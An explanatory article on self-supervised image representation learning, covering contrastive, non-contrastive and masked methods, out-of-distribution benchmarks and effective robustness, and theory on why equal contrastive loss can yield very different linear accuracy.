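# How self-supervised image representations generalise out of distribution, and how the choice of augmentations shapes it

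## What do self-supervised methods train on, and what counts as working under distribution shift?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled images, using a task made from the images themselves. For example, the network may have to match two altered copies of one photograph or fill in a missing part of an image. After training, people keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation, or features. A simple classifier trained on some labelled examples can then often use these features to tell dogs from cats, or healthy tissue from tumour.

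The images that such a classifier meets in use rarely match the ones it was trained on. A hospital may change its staining procedure, or a system trained on photographs may be given drawings. Data that follow the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), data that do not are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between the two is a distribution shift. In self-supervised learning, the encoder is trained on unlabelled images and the classifier on labelled ones, so test images can differ from either set. Most benchmarks define the shift by the labelled set only. They would count sketches as OOD if every labelled example was a photograph, even though an encoder pretrained on a large web collection may already have been trained on many sketches.

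### One image through SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, and most of its parts also appear in other methods. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the training program cuts out a random patch, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and sometimes flips it left to right. It then randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, sometimes removes the colour, and sometimes blurs the result. These random changes are called augmentations. The program makes two views of each photograph this way, with new random choices each time, so one view might show the dog's head in a greenish tint and the other its hind legs and some grass in grey. The two views form a positive pair. A view of the dog and a view of any other photograph in the batch form a negative pair.

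Both views go through the same encoder, typically a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer convolutional network), which outputs 2,048 numbers per view. A small network called the projection head maps these to a shorter vector, and the loss is computed only from that vector. After training, researchers discard the head and use the encoder's output as the representation. Chen and colleagues found that placing a learnable nonlinear head between the representation and the loss substantially improved the representation.

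### The two contrastive losses

SimCLR's loss belongs to a type called InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, first wrote down for a method that predicts later parts of a signal from earlier ones. For one view with projected vector $z$, its partner $z^+$ and $n$ negatives $z_1^-, \dots, z_n^-$, it reads

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(z,z^+)/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(s(z,z_i^-)/\tau)}$$

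Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. The numerator grows when the two views of the dog get similar vectors, and the sum in the denominator grows when the dog's vector resembles those of other photographs. The fraction is the probability that a classifier would give to the true partner among $n+1$ candidates, and the loss is the ordinary classification loss for that prediction. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. When it is low, the few most similar negatives dominate the sum.

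If the network gave every image the same vector, all candidates would get the same score, the fraction would be $1/(n+1)$, and the loss would be $\log(n+1)$. With a batch of 4,096 photographs, each view has 8,190 negatives, so the loss would be about 9.01, the same as for random guessing. The negatives therefore penalise a constant output. Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that the best possible score involves no class labels and is proportional to $p(x^+ \mid x)/p(x^+)$, the factor by which seeing one view raises the probability of the other.

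A second contrastive loss matters mainly because theorists can analyse it. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, defined it for an encoder $f$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

The first average runs over positive pairs and rewards a large inner product between their features. The second runs over pairs of independently drawn views and penalises any inner product other than zero, so unrelated images should end up with features at right angles. InfoNCE, by contrast, keeps falling as the features of negatives move past the right angle towards opposite directions. The loss is derived from spectral clustering. Minimising it recovers, up to a linear transformation, the leading eigenvectors of the augmentation graph,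 whose edges join views that can come from the same image. In HaoChen and colleagues' tests, the loss performed about as well as SimCLR's and did not need large batches.

Suppose, for example, that the images fall into two equally common groups whose views never coincide, and the encoder sends one group to $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and the other to $(0, \sqrt{2})$. Positive pairs have inner product 2, which contributes −4. Two independent views fall in the same group half the time, with squared inner product 4, and in different groups otherwise, with squared inner product 0, so these pairs contribute +2. The total is −2, compared with −1 for the best constant output. It is the same whether the groups are dogs and cats or indoor and outdoor shots.

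### Methods without negative pairs, and methods that predict masked parts

If negatives serve only to prevent collapse, in which the network gives every image the same output, another mechanism might replace them. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) presented BYOL, in which an online network receives one view of an image and predicts a target network's output for another view. Gradients update only the online network, which has an extra predictor module, while the target's weights are a slow moving average of the online weights. A constant output would still minimise the loss, but training did not collapse. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) then removed the moving average as well. Its method, SimSiam, uses the same weights for both views and keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient, which treats the target vector as a constant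 in each update. Removing only the stop-gradient made the loss quickly reach its minimum of −1 and cut a linear classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. DINO, presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), also has a slow-moving target, called the teacher. The teacher receives only two large crops, while the student also receives several small ones and learns to match the teacher's output distribution. Centring the teacher's output stops one dimension from dominating, and sharpening it stops the distribution from becoming uniform, so together they prevent collapse.

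Masked prediction does not need pairs of views. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divide an image into patches and remove 75% of them at random. The encoder, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), receives only the remaining quarter. A small decoder then reconstructs the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches. The proportion removed has to be high because neighbouring patches are so similar that a network could fill a small gap by extending lines and textures. This method, MAE, works with cropping as its only augmentation. I-JEPA, from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), also masks part of the image but predicts the features of the hidden region instead of its pixels. *From Alignment to Prediction*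 (2026) describes such a system as having a context encoder for the visible part, a target encoder for the hidden part and a predictor between them. Gradients do not reach the target encoder directly, so the guard against collapse is much the same as in BYOL. I-JEPA is meant to avoid hand-designed view augmentations, though what to mask is still a design choice.

### Four ways for the test to differ

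"Works out of distribution" can mean at least four things, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

Under distribution shift, the appearance of images may change while their classes stay the same, as when a dog is sketched instead of photographed or the same tissue is stained differently. The encoder then has to give similar features to images of the same class that look different.

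The correlation between the label and something else in the picture may change. If nearly all training cows stand on grass, grass predicts "cow", and a classifier that relied on it may misclassify a cow on a beach. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme version in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* They joined handwritten digits to small photographs, so that in training a 0 always came with a car and a 1 always with a plane. At test time they paired digits and photographs at random, which removed the correlation while each half still looked as it did in training.

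New subgroups of a known class may appear. For example, a classifier that learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels has to recognise a husky as a dog, so the features need to place the unseen breed near the familiar ones.

The task itself may be new, with its own set of labels. Chen and colleagues tested SimCLR this way on 12 other image classification datasets. An existing classifier can't output the new labels, so researchers have to train a new one. The score therefore measures how reusable the features are, not whether an already trained classifier stays accurate under distribution shift.

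The benchmarks below recur throughout the literature. Several build on ImageNet, a collection of over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark | What the test images are | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs for the ImageNet classes, from a repeat of the original collection procedure | Slight change of appearance |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | Appearance |
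| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 classes | Appearance |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Mixed; selected for difficulty |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects or compression | Appearance |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects in varied scenes; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet | Background and viewpoint |
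| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object in six styles, among them photographs, clip art and paintings | Appearance |
| BREEDS | ImageNet classes merged into broader ones, with different subclasses in training and test | New subgroups |
| Camelyon17 | Patches of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at a hospital absent from training; the label is tumour or no tumour | Appearance (staining and imaging) |
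| FMoW | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 after training on 2002 to 2013, scored on the worst region | Time and region |

Results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A need careful interpretation. ImageNet-C uses synthetic alterations, and Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found among 204 ImageNet models that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak guide to robustness on unmodified images from a new source. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so weaker models score near chance on it, while stronger ones improve steeply. A large gain on ImageNet-A can therefore exaggerate the difference between models.

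### Linear probing and fine-tuning

An encoder outputs features, not class labels, so every score also depends on how the tester adds and trains a classifier. In linear probing, the tester freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. In fine-tuning, the tester trains the encoder further, together with the classifier, on the labelled data. Fine-tuning usually gives higher in-distribution accuracy, but it can damage features that would have helped under a shift.

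Fine-tuning and linear probing can rank encoders differently. When He and colleagues shortened MAE's decoder from eight blocks to one, accuracy after fine-tuning barely changed (from 84.9% to 84.8%), but linear probe accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 65.5%. They attribute the drop to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in reconstruction. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers, whereas a linear probe leaves them unchanged. A linear probe can also miss information that the features contain. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, a linear classifier recognised 64.6% of speech sounds, while a classifier with one hidden layer recognised 72.5% from the same features.

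A standard OOD test trains the classifier on ID labels and then evaluates it on shifted images without further training. Shi and colleagues instead freeze the encoder and train the linear classifier on a small amount of labelled OOD data, to judge the features separately from a classifier that may have learned to rely on a spurious cue. This is reasonable to measure, but it requires labels from the new domain, which a user may not have, and the results are not comparable with those of the standard test.

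### Why OOD accuracy needs ID accuracy beside it

Models that do better on ordinary test data usually do better on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted ID accuracy against OOD accuracy for thousands of models. When they rescaled both axes to stretch the ends near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line for many shifts. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variance across 219 models for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% across 162 models for FMoW. Changing the model size, the training time or the amount of ID training data moved models along the line.

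So a higher OOD score may only mean a better model all round. Take an example from Taori and colleagues. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift. Model B scores 90% and 76%. By OOD accuracy alone, B wins by a point. Now suppose (these two figures are invented) that ordinary models with 80% ID accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted data, and those with 90% typically reach 79%. Model A then stands 7 points above expectation and model B 3 points below. Taori and colleagues call this difference effective robustness:

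$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the ID accuracy. The term needs watching, since Shi and colleagues use it for the plain drop from ID to OOD accuracy, which in the example is 5 points for A and 14 for B.

A change to the training may lift a model above the line by lowering its ID accuracy more than its OOD accuracy, so positive effective robustness is not always an improvement. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention brings. On a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to withstand tiny worst-case changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5. Among the accurate models in that 2020 study, the ones that stood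 out on new test sets such as ImageNet-V2 had mostly trained on far more data, and even they were only about one or two points above the line.

*DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large successor to DINO, reports linear-probe gains over its predecessor, DINOv2, of 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. These are gains in raw accuracy, and how much of them is effective robustness depends on the ID accuracies and the baseline. When models are pretrained on different data, researchers also have to choose the baseline. Miller and colleagues found, for example, that models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the common line for FMoW but followed a different one for wildlife photographs from camera traps.

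On Camelyon17, the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy does not hold. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance for a binary label, to 95% at the unseen hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strong data augmentation reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

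## Why can two representations with the same contrastive loss perform so differently?

Engineers who pretrain an encoder without labels have little except the contrastive loss to judge it by. One line of theory proves something close to the claim that a lower loss always means better features, provided the augmentations have certain properties. Researchers disagree about whether real augmentations have them. Without these properties, the loss guarantees almost nothing about how well the features will work, even on test images from the training distribution.

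### The augmentation graph and its guarantee

A contrastive loss contains no term that rewards similar features for a terrier and a spaniel, so it isn't obvious why a linear classifier on the learned features can separate dogs from cats. HaoChen and colleagues explain this through chains of similar images. Two French bulldogs may look quite different, but there are photographs of other bulldogs that lie between them, each close enough to the next that augmentation could turn both into the same view.

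The augmentation graph makes this precise. Its nodes are all the views that augmentation could produce from any image in the population, including images that no training set contains. The edge between two views $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x' \mid \bar{x})\right]$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a random unaltered image and $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})$ is the probability that augmentation turns it into $x$. The weight is therefore the probability of drawing the two views as a positive pair. For a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog it is practically zero.

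Suppose this graph consists of four equally common pieces with no edges between them: terriers, spaniels, tabbies and Siamese cats. An encoder with two outputs could treat dogs and cats as the two groups of the earlier example, which gives a spectral contrastive loss of −2, the lowest possible with two outputs. An encoder that groups terriers with tabbies and spaniels with Siamese cats also reaches −2, but a linear classifier on its features does no better than chance at separating dogs from cats. With four outputs, the lowest loss is −4, and every encoder that reaches it gives the four breeds feature vectors at right angles to one another, so a linear classifier can merge the breeds into whatever classes the task uses.

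The general guarantee follows the same logic. For an encoder $f$ with $d$ outputs, and for any $d' \le d$, it reads

$$\mathrm{error}(f) \;\lesssim\; c_1\,\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_{d'+1}} \;+\; c_2\,\frac{d'\left(\mathcal{L}(f) - \min \mathcal{L}\right)}{\left(\lambda_{d+1} - \lambda_{d'}\right)^2}$$

The left side is the error of the best linear classifier on the features, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The number $\alpha$ is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the class from a single view. HaoChen and colleagues expect it to be tiny, since a crop of a husky is almost never identical to a crop of a Birman cat. The difference $\mathcal{L}(f) - \min \mathcal{L}$ is how far the loss remains above its minimum after training.

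The $\lambda$s are the eigenvalues, from smallest to largest, of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the edge weights. They measure how easily the graph can be cut into pieces. A graph in $m$ disconnected pieces has exactly $m$ eigenvalues equal to zero. If $\lambda_{d+1}$ is close to zero, the graph can be cut into $d+1$ pieces without severing much edge weight, and if it is large, any such cut has to go through a densely connected group. We can also picture this as a random walk that starts at one view of a dog and repeatedly jumps to another view of some image that could have produced the current one. Roughly speaking, the guarantee is strong when the walk covers its own piece of the graph long before it crosses into another class.

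The bound does not depend on the kind of network or the training procedure, so it is the same for any two encoders with the same loss and the same number of outputs.

### A hypercube with good and bad minimisers

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where such a guarantee is vacuous. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten numbers, with fixed weights. The augmentation leaves those ten unchanged and multiplies the other 40 by a single random factor between 0 and 1.

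This augmentation changes only what is irrelevant to the label, which seems ideal, but views of two different inputs never coincide. Shrinking a number does not change its sign, so replacing every number in a view by its sign recovers the original input exactly. The augmentation graph therefore has $2^{50}$ separate pieces (about $10^{15}$), one for each input, and no practical encoder has that many outputs.

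Saunshi and colleagues trained encoders with 20 outputs on 50,000 inputs and measured linear accuracy on 12,500 others. The MLP in the table is a small network with one hidden layer, Adam is a standard optimiser, and weight decay is a penalty on large weights. The figures for trained encoders are averages over ten runs.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good minimiser (exists in theory) | 4.939 | 100% |
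| Bad minimiser (exists in theory) | 4.939 | 50% |
| MLP, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| MLP, Adam with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Two encoders can have the same contrastive loss and still differ this much in performance. One could output the first ten numbers of a view, and the other could output the signs of numbers 11 to 20. The augmentation changes neither output, and both are spread evenly over the same 1,024 combinations, so every contrastive loss has the same value for both. But the first output determines the label, while the second is unrelated to it, so a classifier that uses the second does no better than chance.

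Of the trained encoders, the one with the worst loss was by far the most accurate. The two MLPs had nearly the same loss, but adding weight decay raised accuracy by 15 points, much more than the variation between runs.

The linear encoder did well because it can't undo the scaling. That would require taking a sign, which is not a linear operation. If the encoder uses one of the last 40 numbers, its output varies between views of the same input, and this variation makes up a quarter of that output's total variance. The first ten numbers don't vary between views, so the linear encoder with the lowest loss must keep them. An MLP can approximate the sign function and so undo the scaling, after which the last 40 numbers are as good as the first ten for lowering the loss.

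Saunshi and colleagues also proved a bound for linear encoders in a simpler version of this task, where the label is the first number. With the spectral loss, the error is at most a constant times the gap between the encoder's loss and the lowest loss any linear encoder can achieve. This bound is useful even though the augmentation graph is in $2^{50}$ pieces, because it takes into account which functions the encoder can compute.

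### Why shuffling the features leaves the loss unchanged

Encoders that minimise the contrastive loss but perform badly also exist outside the hypercube example. Suppose we have $N$ photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, and no view of one photograph could also be a view of another. We can take any encoder, however good, and swap the features of two photographs, A and B. Each view of A gets the vector that the corresponding view of B had (the one with the same crop position and colour change), and each view of B gets A's.

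Swapping the features of photographs A and B gives a valid encoder, because each view belongs to only one photograph and so still gets a single vector. Two views of A now have the similarity that two views of B had, and a view of A has the similarity to a view of any third photograph that B's view had. Since training draws every photograph equally often and alters them all in the same random ways, the average over all pairs is unchanged. Repeated swaps can produce any shuffling of the features among the $N$ photographs, so every such shuffling leaves the loss unchanged.

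The classes do not survive this. After a random shuffle, dog and cat labels are scattered at random over a fixed set of points, and a linear classifier has to find a boundary between them. Counting shows how hopeless that is. With ten features and 1,000 photographs, linear classifiers can split the points in about $10^{23}$ ways at most, while there are about $10^{299}$ ways to label half of them as dogs. Even if each classifier may get 30% of the photographs wrong, all of them together cover fewer than one labelling in ten billion. So nearly every shuffle pushes the error of the best linear classifier above 30%. Saunshi and colleagues proved the general statement: for any encoder with $d$ outputs there is another with the same or lower loss and an error of at least

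$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d \log N}{N}}\right)$$

With many images and comparatively few features, this is close to chance. Any guarantee that uses only the loss, the data and the augmentations must therefore allow for chance accuracy when views never overlap. The bound of HaoChen and colleagues does, because if each image is a separate piece of the graph, the first $N$ eigenvalues are zero, and the bound has zeros in its denominators when the encoder has fewer outputs than there are images.

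The argument fails when different images share views. If A and B share a view, that view can have only one vector, so A's features can't change independently of B's. The features of images connected through shared views therefore have to change more or less together, and if each connected group is a whole class, shuffling the groups does no harm.

The two camps agree on this point. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), who defend the overlap explanation in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, prove a similar result: with $K$ classes, an encoder can minimise the loss and still have an accuracy of about $1/K$ if the features of different images are scattered at random. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) prove that when positive pairs vary only some of the factors behind the data, a representation that distorts those factors can even have a strictly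 lower loss than any that preserves their geometry.

### A ResNet with low loss and poor accuracy

The lemma shows that bad encoders exist as mathematical functions, but not whether a real network could be one. Saunshi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the full set of SimCLR augmentations and a slightly modified ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50). Before computing the loss, they subtracted from each feature vector the average vector of its class, which removes much of what a linear classifier could use. Training then lowered the loss using whatever else distinguishes one photograph from another.

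The resulting representation had a low contrastive loss but poor linear accuracy. Both figures come from images outside the training set, so overfitting does not explain this.

The ResNet was deliberately made to fail, which required labels that self-supervised learning doesn't use. The loss calculation also assumes that different classes share no views. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to produce such a representation. With the same full set of augmentations, three different architectures trained in the normal way all reached similar accuracy for a given loss. But the ResNet's failure shows that low loss can't be the whole reason for their success, since a representation can have low loss and still fail on the same images with the same augmentations.

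### Do real augmentations overlap?

To find out which case of the lemma applies to real images, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class to identify which image an augmented view came from. They tested it on new views of the same images and repeated the experiment for all ten classes. Accuracy was above 99.5% with both the full set of SimCLR augmentations and weaker sets. No classifier could have scored this high if different images in the same class often produced the same view.

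They also proved what such a figure would do to the guarantee. If the lowest possible error in naming the source image is $\tau$, then

$$\lambda_{d+1} \le \frac{2\tau}{1 - d/N}$$

When $\tau = 0.005$ and there are far fewer features than images, the eigenvalue is at most about 0.01. The guarantee is then informative only if training brings the loss within order $\tau^2$ of its minimum, which is a very strict condition.

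But the guarantee is about the population, and 5,000 images are a tiny sample of it. HaoChen and colleagues had written a year earlier that the graph of a finite dataset "would be nearly empty", because two images in it almost never share a view, and the classifier test confirms this. They therefore built their theory on the population graph, which they describe as very sparse but not empty. To see roughly how much the sample size matters, suppose a typical view could equally well have come from one in every million other photographs of its class. Among 5,000 candidates, such a photograph would turn up about 0.5% of the time, so the classifier would still be right more than 99.5% of the time. Among a billion, there would be about a thousand such photographs.

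The test result is equally consistent with there being no rivals. Saunshi and colleagues conclude only that practice may be closer to the disjoint case than people think, which seems right.

This objection applies more strongly to the theory of Zhang and colleagues, which extends *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), because they define the graph on the images of the unlabelled dataset itself. They can reply that they need only paths. Two cars don't have to share a view directly if a chain of other cars links them, and a few thousand very rare shared views could connect a class of 5,000 images with little effect on the classifier. But their guarantee assumes that training brings the two views of *every* positive pair to within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the gap between contrastive loss and classification loss can grow with $\varepsilon$ times the radius of the graph. If the links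 are rare views, their features have to match closely too, and a low average loss hardly ensures that. Stronger augmentation would make the links more common, but, as *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out in a study of graph-structured data, it also makes close alignment harder to reach.

Zhang and colleagues measured overlap on CIFAR-10 but defined it differently. They made 20 cropped views of each test image and drew an edge between two images if their closest views had nearly the same features in a pretrained network.

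| Share of the image that a crop keeps | Overlap between images | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Most images isolated | 25% |
| 8–100% | 96.4% of edges within a class | 75% |
| 1–3% | 87.6% of edges between classes | 29% |

With ten equally common classes, edges drawn at random would run between classes 90% of the time, so the tiniest crops had lost nearly all information about the class. The middle row is what the overlap explanation predicts. (Its crops go down to 8% of the image, while those in the classifier test kept at least 30%, so the classifier also had an easier job than it would have had with these crops.)

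These edges differ from the theorem's edges, however. A trained network can give two close-ups of tyres nearly identical features even when many of their pixels differ, and a classifier could use those pixels to identify the source. Both measurements can therefore be correct, because real views almost never coincide exactly within a dataset but many of them look alike to a trained network. But a network's features already reflect its inductive bias, meaning whatever in its architecture or training favours some solutions over others with the same loss. Saunshi and colleagues say the theory leaves out this bias, so similarity in feature space can't show that the augmentations alone explain how well a representation performs.

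HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, accept the criticism and revise the theory to address it. Instead of counting every disconnected piece of the graph, they count only those that the given type of network can separate. Two groups of views count as one if no function the network can compute gives them clearly different outputs, even if they share no view. The theory still relies on connected classes, but it no longer offers a guarantee that holds for every network. It explains why a linear encoder succeeds on the hypercube even though the graph is in $2^{50}$ pieces.

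If overlap linked every image of a class and training aligned all the links perfectly, each class would shrink to a single point. Zhang, Lu and Xuan (2023), in *How does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?*, found that classes were much more spread out in a contrastive ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class 89% of the time, but among its 1,000 nearest neighbours the share fell to 71%. For a network trained with labels, it stayed at about 97%. In the contrastive features, a bird against a blue sky could lie close to an aeroplane against a blue sky, while dissimilar images of the same class lay far apart. Long chains of overlapping images with imperfect alignment would produce this pattern, but so would a network that simply gives similar-looking images similar features without any exact overlap. The finding therefore rules out only the version of the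 theory in which overlap links the whole class and alignment is perfect.

### From the training distribution to new data

All the theorems and experiments so far are in-distribution, with test images like those used for pretraining. Distribution shift adds a further difficulty because the loss is an average over training views only. Two encoders that agree on those views have the same loss, however much they differ on other images.

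A small change to the hypercube example illustrates this. Let the label be the first number, and suppose that in all the training data the eleventh number happens to equal the first. One encoder outputs the first number and another outputs the sign of the eleventh. Their features are identical on the training data, so they have the same loss, produce the same classifier and score perfectly on an ordinary test set. If the eleventh number then becomes independent of the first, the first encoder still gives 100% accuracy but the second gives 50%. The cow on the beach is the same case, with grass as the eleventh number. A labelled test set from the training distribution would have exposed the bad minimiser in the original hypercube example, but it would not do so here.

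When the new images look unlike anything in pretraining, the loss constrains the features even less. If the pretraining data contain no sketches, one can change an encoder's output on every sketch without changing its loss at all. Overlap among the training images would not help, because even a loss that fixed the features of every photograph would leave those of sketches open. (If pretraining does include unlabelled sketches, then connections between sketches and photographs in the augmentation graph start to matter.)

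In practice, training doesn't seem to pick arbitrarily among the functions that fit the data. If it did, ID accuracy probably wouldn't predict OOD accuracy as closely as Miller and colleagues found for many shifts. Camelyon17 is a reason not to rely on this, because scores at the unseen hospital vary widely, much as we would expect if the solutions agree on the training distribution but differ outside it.

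## What decides which low-loss solution training finds?

When many encoders could reach a similarly low loss, the architecture and the training procedure determine which one training finds. The architecture limits which functions the encoder can compute and makes some of them much easier to learn than others. During training, the encoder also learns some properties of the images long before others, and the early ones can lower the loss so far that little remains to be learned.

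### Sixteen pixels that identify an image

Saunshi and colleagues built a shortcut into CIFAR-10 to find out which networks would rely on it. After augmenting an image, they overwrote 16 of its 1,024 pixels with a 128-bit hash of the original, a random-looking string of bits that differs between photographs. All views of a photograph therefore have the same values in those 16 pixels. An encoder that uses only these "hash pixels" can match every view to its partner, but its features then contain no information about the class.

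Without hash pixels, a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (which also divides the image into patches but combines them with small fully connected networks) performed similarly. With hash pixels, the transformer and the Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet-18, but their linear accuracy fell close to random guessing. The ResNet-18 did not use the hash pixels and classified about as well as before, although its loss stayed far above the minimum. The results with hash pixels were measured on images outside the training set.

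The likely reason is that the networks treat position differently, though the experiment did not test this. The transformer adds a position code to every patch, and the Mixer has separate weights for each patch position, so both can easily pick out pixels in fixed places. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, and a ResNet averages its last feature maps over the whole image, which makes a single pixel hard to isolate.

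Architectures also differ in accuracy at the same loss under less artificial conditions. When Saunshi and colleagues removed random cropping from the augmentations, or both cropping and flipping, these differences grew. On news articles, they compared a model that averages word vectors with a recurrent network and a transformer. The averaging model had a somewhat worse contrastive loss but the best accuracy in every setting, about 90% at classifying articles into four topics. The other two models did badly when the two views were the first and second halves of an article, but recovered when the full article could also serve as a view. The overlap explanation doesn't predict this recovery, because adding the unaltered text makes it less likely that two different articles share a view.

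### How a smaller class of functions helps

A restricted class of encoders can exclude the bad minimisers. The bound of Saunshi and colleagues for linear encoders on the hypercube follows from a more general one, which covers encoders of the form $f(x) = W^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and training adjusts only the matrix $W$. For an encoder with $d$ outputs and any $d' \le d$,

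$$\mathrm{error}(f) \le \frac{4\left(2\Delta + \sqrt{R}\right)}{\lambda_{d'+1}} + \frac{2d'\left(\mathcal{L}(f) - \min_{W}\mathcal{L}\right)}{(1-\lambda_{d'})\left(\lambda_{d+1}-\lambda_{d'}\right)^2}$$

The formula resembles the guarantee for the augmentation graph, with three changes. First, the loss has to be close to the lowest that this class of encoder can reach, rather than the lowest that any function can reach. Second, the $\lambda$s depend on $\phi$. Each $\lambda$ corresponds to a direction in feature space and is the share of variance along it that comes from differences between views of the same image. Third, the first term has a new numerator, in which $\Delta$ is how often a labelling of the views disagrees with the true label of the source image, and $R$ is the squared error of the best linear function of $\phi$ for predicting that labelling. The bound holds for whichever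 labelling makes the numerator smallest.

On the hypercube, where $\phi$ is the input itself, $\lambda$ is 0 for the ten numbers that the augmentation does not change and 1/4 for the other 40. If the label is the first number, a linear function reproduces it exactly, so the first term is 0. The second term is 320 times the gap in loss. The bound is therefore better than chance only if the gap is below about 0.0016, which is strict but possible.

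A restriction can also exclude the good solutions. If no function of $\phi$ comes close to the label, $R$ is large and the bound is useless. If $\phi$ is rich enough to express every function of the views, the result reduces to the older guarantee, which depends on overlap.

For nonlinear networks, HaoChen and Ma count only the clusters of views that the given type of network can separate. If there are $m$ such clusters and they are about equally common, $m$ features are enough for an error of roughly $\alpha/\beta$. Here $\alpha$ is an upper bound on the probability that a positive pair crosses between clusters, and $\beta$ measures how strongly each cluster holds together for these networks.

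The main benefit is that fewer features are needed. In their version of the hypercube, a linear encoder needs only ten features to predict any one of the ten unaltered numbers. For encoders that can compute any function, they proved that useless minimisers exist at every size up to $2^{49}$ features. Convolution also reduces the number of features needed when the informative part of the input can appear anywhere. If that part is a stretch of ten numbers somewhere among 50, a one-layer convolutional network succeeds with 1,024 features, while a fully connected one can still end up with a useless minimiser at anything below 25,600. With fewer features, the classifier also needs fewer labelled examples.

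HaoChen and Ma tested whether real networks are restricted in this sense by training several on CIFAR-10 to produce $m$ uncorrelated outputs that change as little as possible between views. The values below measure how much the outputs still changed on test images, so a low one means the network can divide the images into about $m$ groups while separating few positive pairs.

| Outputs ($m$) | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer | ResNet-101 |
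|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.138 | 0.168 | 0.163 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.459 |

HaoChen and Ma conclude that the networks can form ten groups but not 300. This need not conflict with the result of Saunshi and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 classifier could identify which of 5,000 images of a single class a view came from. That classifier had trained on the same 5,000 images, and what it learned about them need not divide unseen images into stable groups. A high value in the table could also mean that training failed to find a good division that the network could have represented, and HaoChen and Ma call the test a crude surrogate.

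A more serious limitation is that their theorem requires exactly $m$ features. If there are more, the encoder may use the extra ones for irrelevant features and even leave out relevant ones. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features whatever the data, and nobody knows $m$ for photographs.

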